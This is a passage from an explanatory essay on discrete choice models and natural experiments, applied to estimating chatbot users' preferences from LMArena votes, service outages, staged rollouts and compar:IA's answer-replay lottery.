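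The Bay Area Rapid Transit railway in San Francisco gave McFadden a good test of whether such values can predict anything new. Before it opened, his team surveyed commuters and forecast that it would carry 6.3% of trips to work, while the official forecast was about 15%. The actual figure in 1975 was 6.2%. McFadden says the team was partly right for the wrong reasons, because it had overestimated both how far people would walk to a station and how many would keep using buses. An accurate total therefore doesn't prove that the individual values behind it are accurate.

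### The problem with near-duplicates

Under the logit formula, the odds of picking one option over another depend only on those two options. Economists call this the independence of irrelevant alternatives. It lets an analyst learn values from any part of the choice set (the options a person actually had). For example, a site can show visitors two chatbots at a time and still work out how a hundred chatbots would split the market.

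Logit can also give silly answers when two options are nearly identical. Bierlaire's *Nested logit models* works through the textbook example, in which cars and buses are equally good and each get half the travellers. If some of the buses are red and the others blue, and we count them as two options, the formula cuts the car's share to a third. Now suppose an AI service offers a Quick model and a Deep model, each with half the requests, and then lists Deep a second time under another name. Logit predicts that Quick's share will also fall to a third, though nobody who wanted a quick answer has any reason to switch. The prediction is wrong because logit assumes that the noise is independent across options, but the copy of Deep shares whatever unrecorded quality made someone like the original.

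Wise and Hausman (1978), in *A Conditional Probit Model for Qualitative Choice*, called the property "quite unrealistic in many choice situations" and proposed a model in which the noise of different options can be correlated. McFadden, in *Modeling the Choice of Residential Location*, relaxed it by allowing for similarities between options. In the simplest model of this type, nested logit, the analyst groups similar options beforehand, so the two Deeps would compete mainly with each other. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences describes a test of the property in which the analyst estimates the values from all the options and then again from only some of them. If the property holds, the values shouldn't change systematically.

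### People who want different things

Two options are often close substitutes because they appeal to the same people. Suppose half the users are patient and choose Deep over Quick nine times out of ten, while the other half are in a hurry and do the reverse. Each half follows the logit formula exactly. When the copy of Deep appears, Quick's share falls from 10% to 5% among patient users and from 90% to 82% among hurried ones. Its overall share falls from 50% to about 44%, rather than to a third. If tastes were stronger, say 99 to 1, it would fall only to 49%.

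This is a mixed logit model. With types of user *k* that make up shares *π(k)* of the population,

*probability of picking i = the sum over all types k of π(k) × (type k's logit probability for i).*

Tomlinson, Ugander and Benson (2021), in *Choice Set Confounding in Discrete Choice*, stress that a group's choices can violate the independence of irrelevant alternatives even when each member's choices satisfy it. But they mainly warn about another assumption, that the options people see don't depend on their tastes. Recommender systems routinely violate this assumption.

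The analyst can also give every user their own weight on each second of waiting, drawn from a bell curve, instead of sorting users into a few types, and then estimate the curve's average and spread. These individual weights are called random coefficients. McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, discussed such a formula but judged the available ways of approximating it too slow to be practical. Analysts now approximate it by computer, averaging the logit formula over many random draws. McFadden and Kenneth Train later proved that a mixed logit can approximate any well-behaved random utility model as closely as one likes. But analysts can estimate how much tastes vary only if the same people choose repeatedly or if the options' shares shift unevenly when the options change.

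Variation in users' tastes also makes the 16-second figure harder to interpret. Suppose half the users lose 0.02 per second and half lose 0.08, so that the average is still 0.05. The first group would wait 40 seconds for a correct fix and the second would wait 10, so users would wait 25 seconds on average rather than 16.

Chatbot users' preferences seem to differ a lot. Garbacea (2026) found in *Personalized Benchmarking* that rankings based on everyone's votes fail to capture most users' individual preferences. Petrova (2026) found in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* that age is the main demographic divide, and that a model's rank can shift substantially between age groups. The overall ranking can also be fragile. Huang (2026) showed in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* that removing 0.003% of the votes on the site Chatbot Arena can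 change which model comes first.

### When price or speed tracks hidden quality

All these models need the noise to be unrelated to the features whose value the analyst wants to measure. Suppose that slower bug fixes also come with clearer explanations, which the log doesn't record, and that these explanations add 0.04 to utility for every extra second of waiting. The wait itself still lowers utility by 0.05 per second, but the analyst will estimate a loss of only 0.01 from the picks and conclude that people are willing to wait 80 seconds for a correct fix. In the same way, if better models cost more, users will seem not to mind high prices, and may even seem to like them. Neither a larger log nor random coefficients would solve this.

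Steven Berry, James Levinsohn and Ariel Pakes found a way to deal with it in *Automobile Prices in Market Equilibrium* (1995), a study of the American car market. Expensive cars tend to have attractions that no dataset lists. Their model therefore gives each car one number for its average appeal, which covers price, recorded features and hidden quality together, and adds random coefficients for differences between buyers. A computer raises the number for any car whose predicted market share is too low and lowers it for any car whose share is too high, until the predictions match actual sales. (In a plain logit this takes one step, since the number is just the logarithm of the car's share divided by the share of people who buy nothing.)

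To work out how much of each car's appeal is due to its price, the analyst then needs an instrument, which is something that changes the price but is unrelated to the car's hidden quality. Berry and his co-authors used the features of competing cars. Manufacturers have to keep the price down on a car with many close rivals, whatever its hidden quality. This works only if a car's hidden quality is unrelated to its rivals' features, which might not be true if manufacturers copy each other. To measure how much users dislike waiting for a chatbot, an analyst would similarly need delays that are unrelated to the answer, such as those on compar:IA when another user's request slows the server.

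### Votes on LMArena

*Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025) applies most of these methods to chatbots. The study, a preliminary draft from December 2025, uses votes from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena). As on compar:IA, visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. LMArena picks the pair at random, also lets visitors say that both answers are bad, and reveals the models' names only after the vote. The data cover 241,768 comparisons and 103 models, from summer 2024 and April to July 2025.

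In Caoui's model, the utility of an answer depends on its style (readability, tone and formatting), the capabilities and hidden quality of the chatbot that wrote it, and Gumbel noise. A vote of "both bad" means that neither answer's utility reached a threshold, which Caoui sets at zero.

Tastes vary between users, as in any model with random coefficients, but they also vary with the prompt. Someone who asks for a concise script presumably dislikes long answers more than someone planning a trip to Paris. Caoui represents the meaning of each prompt with 3,072 numbers, which are similar for similar prompts, then reduces these to three, chosen for how well they predict which features voters favour. The value of each feature can then vary with those three numbers.

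Users care about both a chatbot's capability and how it writes its answers. An extra 10 points on a 100-point index of benchmark scores raises utility by 0.34 on average, enough for a chatbot to win about 58% of decisive votes against an otherwise identical one. A tentative answer ("This might help") lowers utility by 0.22 relative to a neutral one, about the same as losing 6 points on the index. Negative language lowers it by 0.34. Tables, bold text and longer answers all raise it on average.

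Users disagree about style more than the averages suggest. Emoji add 0.09 on average, but users vary so much that about 47% of them dislike emoji, if tastes follow a bell curve. By contrast, nearly everyone values higher benchmark scores. Preferences also depend on the prompt. Tables are most welcome when people want information or practical advice, and can put people off in writing tasks. Difficult words make responses more appealing in maths and coding but less appealing in most requests for practical guidance.

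Caoui then estimates how much users' consumer surplus, the value they get from a product beyond what they pay for it, grew between July 2024 and July 2025. In a logit model, the utility a person can expect from the best of several options is the logarithm of the sum of exp *v* over those options, plus a constant. Caoui calculates this for the leading chatbots available on each date, after adjusting the mix of prompts to match what people ask ChatGPT.

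| | July 2024 | July 2025 | Increase | Credited to model intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users pick the best model for each prompt | 4.60 | 6.35 | 38% | 61% |
| Users stay with one company | 3.38 | 5.21 | 54% | 58% |

To divide the increase between intelligence and style, Caoui recalculates the 2025 figure as if every chatbot wrote in the average style of 2024. In the first case this gives 5.66, so 1.06 of the total gain of 1.75 (61%) remains. Caoui attributes that share to intelligence and the rest to style. Intelligence accounts for 71% of the gain in coding and 56% in practical guidance.

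### What random pairing does and doesn't settle

LMArena chooses the models at random, so hard prompts are as likely to go to a good model as to a bad one, and the difficulty of a prompt can't explain why one model beats another. LMArena also hides the models' names, so a famous brand can't attract votes. So if one model beats another 60% of the time on coding prompts, LMArena's voters prefer its answers to the coding prompts they submit.

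But the site randomises whole models, not their individual features, so a model with high benchmark scores may also appeal to users for other reasons. Caoui gives each chatbot a number for its average appeal, as Berry and his co-authors did for cars, and then relates these numbers to benchmark scores and other capabilities without using an instrument. The 0.34 is therefore an association across 70 chatbots, and part of it could come from some unmeasured quality that improved along with the scores. Chatbots that do extra reasoning before they answer are also less popular than expected from their scores. Caoui thinks this is because they are slow, which is plausible but can't be checked with the LMArena data because they don't include response times.

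Style has the same problem. Caoui acknowledges that longer answers may win because they are more complete, yet counts length as style in the main results. Average length rose from 563 to 995 tokens (pieces of words) between the two periods. By Caoui's estimate of the value of length, that increase adds roughly 0.25, so counting it as intelligence would raise the 61% to about 75%. Caoui promises a check of this kind in an appendix, but the appendix is still blank in the draft.

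Estimates of how much users differ also depend heavily on the assumed bell curve. LMArena's 2025 data identify visitors only within a session, and sessions average only 1.2 contests, so the data offer few chances to see the same person choose twice.

Going from votes to the market takes further assumptions. One is the assumption behind the red and blue bus problem, that every option has its own independent noise. Caoui's list of available chatbots grows from 11 in 2024 to 22 in 2025. Under this assumption, listing each 2024 chatbot twice would have raised the first measure of surplus by ln 2, or 0.69, which is two fifths of the whole gain, without benefiting anyone. That increase would count as intelligence, because Caoui includes the arrival of new models in that category. The actual new chatbots weren't copies, so some of the extra variety is surely valuable, but the 61% doesn't separate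 the effect of better models from the effect of more models.

People in the market choose a chatbot before they see its answer, unlike voters on LMArena. Caoui accounts for this by using each chatbot's typical style for a topic instead of the style of a particular answer. But the calculation still includes the noise as if users could foresee it, even though much of it probably comes from details they would notice only on reading the answer. LMArena also has no prices, switching costs or links to other products such as email. Caoui argues that the lack of prices matters less because only about 5% of ChatGPT's users pay for it. Caoui also accepts that the site's technically minded voters may notice improvements more than most people do, which would make the estimated gains too high.

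The conversion to dollars is the weakest step. A survey-based estimate put the value of chatbots to the average American user at $98 a month in 2024. Caoui treats this as the 2024 surplus and raises it by 38% or 54%, which gives gains of $37 or $53 a month. One unit of utility is then worth $21 if people switch between chatbots and $29 if they don't. The percentages depend on where zero utility is, which can't be determined from picks. Here zero is the point at which a voter calls both answers bad, while the $98 is meant to measure the value of having chatbots over not having them. If life without chatbots were one unit better than that threshold, because people could use a search engine, the same improvement of 1.75 units would be a 49% increase, worth $48 a month.

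## Which accidental changes in an AI service can stand in for an experiment?

To measure how much users dislike waiting, an analyst needs delays that are unrelated to the answer. Overloaded servers, system failures, price changes and model retirements happen in every online service, and they might supply such delays or similar changes in price and quality. Whether one of these accidents can replace an experiment depends on a few conditions, only some of which the analyst can check in the log.

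### From congestion to the cost of a slow reply

Suppose other customers' traffic sometimes congests an AI service. At quiet moments, 10% of replies are slow, and users ask a follow-up question after 50% of all replies. During congestion, 40% of replies are slow and the follow-up rate is 47%. (These numbers are invented.)

The gap of 3 percentage points is the effect of congestion, but the analyst wants the effect of a slow reply, and most replies arrive at the same speed either way. In every thousand replies, congestion slows 300 that would otherwise have been fast, and users ask 30 fewer follow-up questions. If the slower replies account for all 30, then a slow reply lowers the chance of a follow-up by 30 ÷ 300, or 10 points. In general,

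*effect of the condition = change in the outcome ÷ change in the condition,*

which here is (0.47 − 0.50) ÷ (0.40 − 0.10) = −0.10. Statisticians call this the Wald ratio. Congestion is the instrument.

The ratio gives the right answer only if congestion changes waiting times, a condition economists call relevance. We can confirm this from the log, where the share of slow replies rises from 10% to 40%. Economists call the step that measures this rise the first stage.

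Congestion must also occur as if at random, regardless of what users were about to do. This condition would fail if a school class slowed the server just before its lesson ended, because the students were about to stop anyway. Comparing moments within the same hour helps, as does knowing whose traffic caused the congestion.

Congestion must affect follow-up questions only through slow replies. Suppose an overloaded server also cuts some answers short, and these broken answers lower follow-ups by 1 point. Slow replies would then account for only 2 of the 3 points, and their true effect would be 6.7 points instead of 10. The analyst can't see this in a log that records only speed, so they have to ask an engineer what else happens when the servers are full.

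Finally, congestion must push every reply in the same direction, a condition called monotonicity. Congestion might slow 35% of replies but speed up another 5%, because the company sends those requests to an emptier data centre. If a slow reply lowers the follow-up rate by 10 percentage points in the larger group and 30 in the smaller one, congestion lowers the overall rate by 3.5 points through the first group and raises it by 1.5 through the second. Dividing the net drop of 2 points by the net 30% of replies slowed gives an estimate of 6.7 points, which is smaller than the effect in either group.

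Even when all this holds, the 10-point estimate applies only to the 30% of replies that congestion slowed. Another 10% are slow at any hour, perhaps because they are long research reports, and people who request those may expect to wait. The remaining 60% are fast even during congestion. Economists call the estimate a local average treatment effect because it covers only the cases that the instrument, here congestion, affected.

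A flaw in an instrument biases the estimate more when the instrument is weak. If congestion raised the share of slow replies from 10% to only 12%, the 1-point drop caused by broken answers would add 50 points to the estimate instead of 3.3.

The same ratio is useful in deliberate experiments where people can ignore what they are given. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment at Alibaba, the online retailer, in which randomly chosen customer-service workers got an AI assistant that drafted diagnoses and solutions, which they were free to disregard. Comparing workers with and without the assistant shows the effect of having access. Using random access as an instrument gives the effect of use, for workers who use the assistant when they have it. Randomisation satisfies the as-if-random condition, but the analyst must still assume that access makes no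 difference to workers who ignore the drafts.

Some instruments are existing differences between users rather than accidental changes. In *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026) studied how adopting ChatGPT changes what American households do online. Their instrument was the share of browsing time a household spent in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, on sites whose functions a chatbot could take over. They estimate that adoption raised the leisure share of browsing by about 30 percentage points. But a household that was busy with homework and job applications in 2021 may have had more free time by 2024, and so browsed more for leisure, whether or not it used ChatGPT. Blank and colleagues adjust for age, income, region and broad browsing habits, which reduces this problem but doesn't rule it out. The first stage is also small. A household one standard deviation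 more exposed was only 2.5 points more likely to have used ChatGPT by the end of 2024, so if its leisure share rose by an extra quarter of a point for unrelated reasons, that would add 10 points to the estimate.

### When there is a date or a threshold

An accidental change can also be useful without an instrument, if it affects some people but not similar others. In June 2026, a US export control directive cut off all access to Claude Fable 5, a model made by Anthropic, for 19 days. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) compared 297 developers who had used Fable 5 with 8,908 who had used an older model, Opus 4.8, throughout. The outcome was the share of pull requests (proposed code changes) that projects accepted, or "merged", within seven days.

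Hua used a method called difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in the unaffected group from the change in the affected group. This cancels out lasting differences between the groups and anything that happened to both on the same day. The remainder is the effect of the accident, if the groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

Access to Fable 5 raised the merge rate by an estimated 1.4 points, with a margin of error from −1.4 to +4.3. The Wald ratio divides this by the change in use to estimate the effect per pull request that used Fable 5. The developers named Fable 5 in 82.3% of their pull requests before the suspension, 0.9% during it and 26.9% afterwards. Use averaged about 54 points higher with access than without, so the ratio is 1.4 ÷ 0.54, or about 2.6 points. Hua's own estimate is 2.7 points, with a margin of error from −2.6 to +8.0.

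To check whether the groups changed in parallel, Hua compared the suspension with the two weeks before Fable 5 came out. Nobody had the model in either period, so the result should be close to zero. It was −2.6 points, with a margin of error from −6.2 to +1.1. That is compatible with zero but larger in size than the effect Hua was looking for, so the design could easily have missed a benefit of a point or two.

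This doesn't show that developers didn't value the better model. Projects had merged 92.7% of the group's pull requests before the release, which left little room for improvement, and in a sample of 2,019 pull requests, the developers who opened them did 95% of the merging. The drop in use from 82% to 27% isn't good evidence of indifference either, because Hua selected developers who had used Fable 5 in the three days before the suspension, so their use in those days was bound to look high.

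Companies often create a similar comparison by releasing a feature in stages. Change.org, a petition site, gave users in the United States, Britain and Canada an AI writing tool eleven weeks before Australians got it. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) uses Australia as the comparison group. It measures the effect of having access to the tool, because the researchers couldn't reliably tell which petitions were written with AI. Before the launch, they detected similar amounts of AI-written text in Australia and the other countries, which makes it more plausible that petitions in both groups would have changed in the same way without the tool.

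Governments create such comparisons too. Italy blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks in spring 2023, and *Beyond Code* (2025) argues that a sudden loss of access for everyone avoids the problem of people choosing whether and when to take part. According to *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025), one study of the ban found that less experienced developers produced more and better work without ChatGPT.

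The date when people choose to adopt a tool is much weaker evidence. Quispe and Xu (2026), in *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers*, followed 5,346 programmers on GitHub and found that the number of programming languages they used in a month rose by 2.5, from an average of 0.9, when they first used Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code. But a programmer may install the tool because a new project requires an unfamiliar language. Quispe and Xu therefore call their results associations, although the rise held up in many other checks.

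When a rule has a threshold, an analyst can compare people just on either side of it, a method called regression discontinuity. Suppose a chatbot gives priority to accounts that sent at least 100 requests last month. People who sent 99 and people who sent 100 should be much alike, but only the second group gets faster service. A jump in follow-up questions at 100 then suggests that faster service encourages them. If users know the rule, though, some will send pointless requests to reach 100, and the people just above the threshold will be those who care most about speed. An unusually large number of accounts at exactly 100 would be a sign of this. Even without this problem, the result applies only to people near the threshold.

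Sometimes a change affects everyone at once, leaving no comparison group. The analyst can then use an interrupted time series, extending the earlier trend and measuring how far behaviour departs from it. Suppose the regeneration rate had been falling by 0.1 percentage points a week and was 12% when a company retired its old model. We would expect 11.9% the following week. If the rate were 13% instead, we would estimate that the retirement raised it by 1.1 points.

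A simple comparison of results before and after a model upgrade would include the effects of anything else that happened the same week. Hua, who compared developers' work before and after five ordinary upgrades, gives an example. The merge rate fell after Anthropic released Opus 4.7 in April 2026, but Claude Code had a quality problem from 16 to 20 April that also affected the previous model. In a simple comparison, the effect of this fault in the software around the model would be mistaken for an effect of the new model.

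### Where to look for accidents

Most AI services produce several kinds of accidental variation, and each tends to go wrong in its own way.

| Source of variation | Comparison | Likeliest failure |
|---|---|---|
| Outages | Tasks under way during a failure, and similar tasks at other times | People postpone the task or use a rival service |
| Congestion | Requests that met a queue, and requests just before or after | Busy hours bring different people with different tasks |
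| Caching (reusing stored answers or computations) | Requests answered from storage, and requests answered afresh | Common or repeated requests are more likely to be in storage, and they differ from rare ones |
| Staged rollouts | Regions or accounts with and without a feature | The company chooses the early group for a reason related to demand |
| Price changes | Use before and after, compared with models whose price stayed the same | The company changes the price because demand or competition has changed |
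| Usage limits | Accounts just above and just below a threshold | Heavy users reach limits most often, and they save requests as a limit approaches |
| Retired models | Former users of the model, and users of other models | Speed, style and quality all change together |
| Past A/B tests | Groups that the company drew at random | The test changed several things at once |

Past A/B tests are the safest source because the company randomly chose which users saw each version of its product, which makes the groups comparable. But the company ran each test to answer its own question. If it tested a model that was both faster and more accurate, the result doesn't show how much users care about speed.

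Combining several old tests can sometimes separate the effect of speed from the effect of accuracy. Suppose one new model saved 2 seconds and got 1% more answers right, while another took 1 second longer and got 4% more right, and each raised follow-ups by 3 points. If the effects simply add up, both results are possible only if follow-ups rise by one point for each second saved and one point for each extra 1% of correct answers. This works because the two tests changed speed and accuracy in different proportions. It would fail if the second model also had a friendlier tone.

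### When ChatGPT went down

Outages are good candidates because they are sudden and users can't choose them. Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, found that stock trading fell significantly during ChatGPT outages, and fell more for companies with fresh news. This suggests many investors had been using ChatGPT to digest the news. But there are few outages to study. Xiaoxue He (2026), in *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding*, counts 21 full outages during US stock-market hours in 2023 and 2024. Even a million trades during those outages would be in some ways closer to 21 observations than to a million, because whatever else was happening during an outage affected all the trades made during it.

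An analyst can also use outages as an instrument for how much people rely on the tool. *AI Meets the Classroom* (Lehmann, Cornelius and Sting, 2024) uses them to test whether getting solutions from ChatGPT made students worse at later questions. The study followed 113 students in two graduate programming courses at a Dutch university in spring 2023. They did their homework on a website that recorded every attempt at every question, which gave 6,594 answers to analyse.

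The website didn't record whether a student had used ChatGPT, so Lehmann and colleagues estimated it. They asked ChatGPT each question 50 times and measured how similar the student's final code was to the closest ChatGPT solution, on a scale from 0 to 1. They then added up these scores over all the questions a student had already answered.

The instrument for copying on the current question was the number of minutes ChatGPT was down between a student's first and last attempt at that question. For example, if a student worked on a question from nine to eleven and ChatGPT was down for half an hour of that time, the value was 30 minutes. The instrument for past copying was the sum of these minutes over the student's earlier questions.

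In the first stage, students' code resembled ChatGPT's less when there had been more outage time, as expected. In the second stage, each earlier answer identical to one of ChatGPT's lowered the grade on later questions by 0.06, where 1 is a perfect grade. The standard error was 0.02, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. A standard regression that didn't use the outages gave a drop of only 0.02. In that regression, copying also raised the grade on the current question by 0.18, but it had no clear effect in the analysis that used the outages.

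The direction of the main result is plausible, but its size deserves caution. The average similarity score was 0.42, so going from a typical answer to an exact copy would lower later grades by about 0.035. Doing so ten times would lower them by 0.35, a large loss in courses where the average grade was 0.95.

The first stage may be too weak to support such a precise number. By a common rule of thumb, the F-statistic, which measures the instrument's strength, should be at least 10. Lehmann and colleagues report 13.91 for copying on the current question and 5.60 for past copying, but these figures appear to describe the whole regression, including the control variables. Their table has no separate test of the outages. From the p-values for each outage measure, I estimate that the F-statistics for the outages alone are roughly 8 and 10, which is borderline.

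Exposure to outages also depends on the student. Someone who leaves a question open overnight is exposed to more outage time than someone who finishes in ten minutes. The researchers adjust for the time between the first and last attempts, but an outage can itself lengthen that time if the student waits for ChatGPT to come back. Outage time averaged about 15 minutes per answer but reached more than 16 hours, so a few long cases may have a large influence on the results.

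An outage also stops students from asking ChatGPT for explanations, not only from copying its code. If explanations help them learn, losing access to them offsets some of the benefit of not copying, and the study would understate the harm done by copying. The study could instead overstate that harm if struggling with a question during an outage teaches students something they would have missed even when using ChatGPT without copying from it.

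Lehmann and colleagues also ran two laboratory experiments, and an accident in the first one provides better evidence of what students want. The laboratory's computers blocked copying and pasting, which nobody had intended. Three weeks later, the researchers repeated the experiment with new students and working copy and paste. The average number of messages each student sent to the chatbot rose from 4.45 to 7.71, and the share asking for solutions rose from 42% to 64%. After adjusting for differences between the students, the researchers found about three more requests for solutions per person and no increase in requests for explanations.

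They suggest that students intrinsically prefer solutions to explanations. The result fits that, but copy and paste saves more effort with solutions, because students have to get a solution back into the code editor and only need to read an explanation. Part of the shift after the accident would therefore have happened even among students who valued the two equally.

### What search engines learned from their own updates

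Researchers used this kind of variation to study search engines several years before ChatGPT appeared. People click on the first result more than the third partly because it is better and partly because it is first. A search engine that uses clicks as a direct measure of what people want will therefore keep ranking highly whatever is already at the top.

The usual way to separate the two reasons is the position-based model:

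*probability of a click = probability that the user examines that place × probability that the result is relevant.*

Suppose 30% of users click a result when it appears first, and 12% click the same result for the same search when it appears third. The result's relevance hasn't changed, so relevance cancels out when we divide the two click rates, and users examine third place 12 ÷ 30 = 0.4 times as often as first.

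Adjusting for this ratio can change which result looks better. If another result always appears third and is clicked 10% of the time, it would be clicked 10 ÷ 0.4 = 25% of the time in first place. It is therefore more relevant than a result that appears first and is clicked 20% of the time, despite getting half the clicks. The ratio is enough to rank the results, but we still don't know how often users examine first place. A 30% click rate there could mean that everyone looks and 30% find the result relevant, or that 60% look and half of them do.

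A company can measure how much a result's position affects its clicks by swapping results at random, but then some users get worse results. Agarwal, Zaitsev and Joachims (2018), in *Consistent Position Bias Estimation without Online Interventions for Learning-to-Rank*, showed how to use swaps that have already happened. Companies often update their ranking programs and test new ones against old ones, so their logs usually contain results from several programs that order results differently.

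For each search in the log, the analyst works out where each ranker would have put each result. If one ranker puts a result first and another puts it third, clicks on it help to compare those two places. The analyst also has to correct for how often each ranker was in use. For example, a set of results might get 2,400 clicks from the 8,000 times the old ranker showed them in first place, and 240 clicks from the 2,000 times the new ranker showed them in third. The raw clicks differ by a factor of ten, but the clicks per showing are 30% and 12%, and the ratio is 0.4 again.

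If chance decided which ranker handled each search, the results shown first and those shown third are equally relevant on average, so the method works even if nobody makes the same search twice. The method also combines data from all pairs of positions, so comparing first with second and second with third helps to compare first with third.

The ranker is the instrument here. It is relevant if the rankers order results differently. It is as good as random if each ranker gets the same mix of searches. An A/B test guarantees this, but a sequence of updates doesn't, since people may search for different things in December than in June. The condition of no other path requires that the ranker affect clicks on a result only by moving it. This is the most doubtful condition, because a new ranker also changes the neighbouring results, and a result may lose clicks because a better one is now above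 it.

The 2018 paper tested the idea only in simulations. Agarwal, Zaitsev and colleagues compared it with random swaps on two real search engines in *Estimating Position Bias without Intrusive Interventions* (2019). One was the full-text search for arXiv, an online archive of research papers, where they collected about 53,000 searches. Half went to a random-swap experiment and half to three rankers without swaps. The two methods gave closely matching results, and harvesting had narrower margins of error because the position of some 93% of the documents varied among the three rankers.

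The other was the search box in Google Drive, a harder test because its two rankers gave identical top-five lists for about three quarters of the 877,689 searches, making most of the log unusable. The harvested estimates still came close to those from random swaps. An alternative method based on predicting each document's relevance was far off, and raw click rates were even further off.

Later researchers have mainly relaxed the assumption that attention depends only on position. Fang, Agarwal and Joachims (2019), in *Intervention Harvesting for Context-Dependent Examination-Bias Estimation*, separated arXiv searches that used operators such as AND and OR from simpler ones. Random swaps showed that people making simple searches looked further down the list, perhaps because they were exploring. Fang and colleagues recovered the pattern for each kind of search from harvested data with a single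 model. *LLMs for estimating positional bias in logged interaction data* (2025) notes that attention can depend on both row and column on the travel site Viator, which shows results in a grid.

Rare searches are another difficulty, because their results seldom appear in more than one position. *Counterfactual Learning to Rank using Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Estimation* (Tian, Guo and colleagues, 2020) proposed using information from similar searches to estimate how much a result gains from being ranked first. The method was tested only on simulated clicks.

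*Unidentified and Confounded?* (Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke, 2025) works out how much variation is needed to separate the effects of position and relevance in a widely used kind of model that adds a score for each. Suppose some results move between first and second place and others between third and fourth, but none moves between the pairs. We then can't tell from the log whether the bottom results get fewer clicks because they are worse or because fewer people look there. Raising the relevance scores of both bottom results and lowering the scores for their positions by the same amount would leave the predicted clicks unchanged. To separate the two effects, the positions have to form a connected chain, linked either by results that move between them or, approximately, by very similar results that appear in both.

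Even with enough variation, an inaccurate model of user behavior can produce estimates whose errors depend on the old ranker. If the model is less accurate for the kind of result that the ranker puts at the top, its estimate of the effect of position can include those errors.

*Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality* (Hager, Deffayet and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger test, using part of a log of 1.2 billion search sessions released by the Chinese search engine Baidu. Three versions of harvesting gave broadly consistent estimates of how attention declines down the page. Correcting for this decline made predictions of clicks more accurate, but didn't reliably bring rankings closer to experts' judgements of relevance. The experts may have wanted different things from the people searching, or position may have been only one of several reasons why clicks misrepresent what people want.

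## What do slow and stored answers reveal about chatbot users?

Votes for a chatbot's answer may depend on how it reaches the screen, just as clicks on a search result depend partly on where it appears. The designers of the French comparison site expected speed to help. In *compar:IA*, Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) suggest that visitors may see fast answers as more fluent or reliable. In the site's logs, Chen and colleagues found that answers shown instantly lost heavily in the voting. Slow answers won about as often as other answers, but visitors who had waited longer were less likely to ask another question.

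### A lottery to save money

On 16 March 2026, compar:IA began storing its models' first answers so that it could reuse them instead of paying for new ones. When a visitor's prompt exactly matched someone else's recent prompt and went to the same model, the server randomly chose whether to request a new answer or replay a stored one. It kept up to five answers for each combination of model and prompt, and deleted them after 48 hours without use.

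New answers stream onto the screen as the model writes them. The developers wanted replays of stored answers to look similar, so the server sent the stored text in about fifteen pieces with a short pause after each. But a bug cut the pause short whenever the other model produced text. The median replay took 0.3 seconds, compared with 4.3 seconds for fresh answers to the same prompts. The replayed answer therefore appeared in full almost at once, usually while the other model was still writing.

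Visitors had no influence over the draw, so it worked much like an experiment, though its purpose was to cut costs. It is harder to work out which answers were in the draw. The server could replay an answer only if it had one stored, and prompts that many people type differ from other prompts. Many were short questions, such as what the capital of France is, and the most common prompt accounts for 19% of the answers in the draw. Comparing replays with all fresh answers might therefore mean comparing pupils doing a set exercise with people who had questions of their own.

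Chen and colleagues therefore used only the fresh answers that the server could have replaced with a stored one. The published log doesn't mark these answers, so they reconstructed the store's contents from earlier conversations. This gave them 11,699 answers, of which 65% were replays and the rest fresh. They also compared answers from the same week, because the share of replays jumped from 42% to 74% in early April.

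If the draw was fair, replayed and fresh answers from the same model to the same prompt should have gone to similar people, and they did. The time of day, the visitors' experience with the site and the answer's position on the screen were about the same for both. Replays were 1.3% longer, which is too little to matter. Of the replays, 93% matched an earlier fresh answer word for word, and the rest probably copied conversations missing from the published data.

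### Same words, fewer votes

When users chose between a replayed answer and a fresh one, they picked the replay in only 22% of 474 votes. Chen and colleagues compared votes on the same prompt and adjusted for which two models were competing. They estimated that replaying an answer lowered its chance of winning a decisive vote (one that isn't a tie) by 25.8 percentage points. The true loss is probably between 17 and 34 points (standard error 4.4). By comparison, an answer 2.7 times as long as its rival wins about 14 points more often on the same site.

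Some stored texts received decisive votes both when streamed and when replayed. Across 265 of these, the same text won an average of 57% of its votes when streamed and 29% when replayed, so the difference can't be explained by the replays being worse written. The comparison isn't fully random, because each text was streamed before it was replayed, and an answer can go out of date. But the delay was typically under an hour, and when Chen and colleagues removed prompts that depend on the date or current events from the main analysis, the loss was still 24.7 points.

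Replays could also have changed who voted. About 77% of the conversations with an answer in the lottery ended without a final vote, so if replays had provoked annoyed visitors into voting, the votes would exaggerate how many people disliked them. But replays hardly changed the share of conversations without a vote. Chen and colleagues also calculated the largest possible distortion if replays made every visitor more likely to vote, or every visitor less likely. Even with that distortion, and after allowing for chance, the loss was at least 20 points.

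Replays seem to be rated worse partly, but not only, because the answer beside them is visibly being written. Visitors can also give a single answer a thumbs-up, and when both answers were fresh, 5.6% of answers received one. That rate was 3.0 percentage points lower for a replay beside a fresh answer and 1.4 points lower for a replay beside another replay.

### The reasons voters gave

Voters can attach labels to their choice. The table shows how much more or less often they applied each label to a replay than to a fresh answer, in percentage points.

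| Label | Answers to the same prompt | The same stored text |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | −21.0 | −23.2 |
| Superficial | +12.7 | +12.2 |
| Incorrect | +8.0 | +7.0 |

The right-hand column is striking because the words were identical. Showing a text faster doesn't make it less complete, yet voters described their choice as if the content had been worse. The labels are optional and voters pick them along with the winner, so they may be justifications rather than beliefs. A company that took them at face value would try to write fuller and more accurate answers, although showing the same answers more slowly might have worked.

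There are at least two possible explanations for the penalty. People may infer effort from what they see. Chen and colleagues cite 2011 experiments by Ryan Buell and Michael Norton, in which people valued a simulated travel website more when it displayed the work it was doing. Alternatively, text that unfolds gradually may be easier to read, while people skim a block that appears all at once. The loss was 48 points for long answers and 19 points for short ones, which might favour the second explanation, but a more formal test didn't confirm that length mattered.

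These explanations imply different things about what users want. If streaming makes text easier to follow, it helps readers. If it only makes the model seem to have worked harder, voters are rewarding an impression that may be false. Chen and colleagues propose an experiment in which some readers learn that software sets the pace regardless of the work done. If the penalty came from readers judging effort, knowing this should weaken it.

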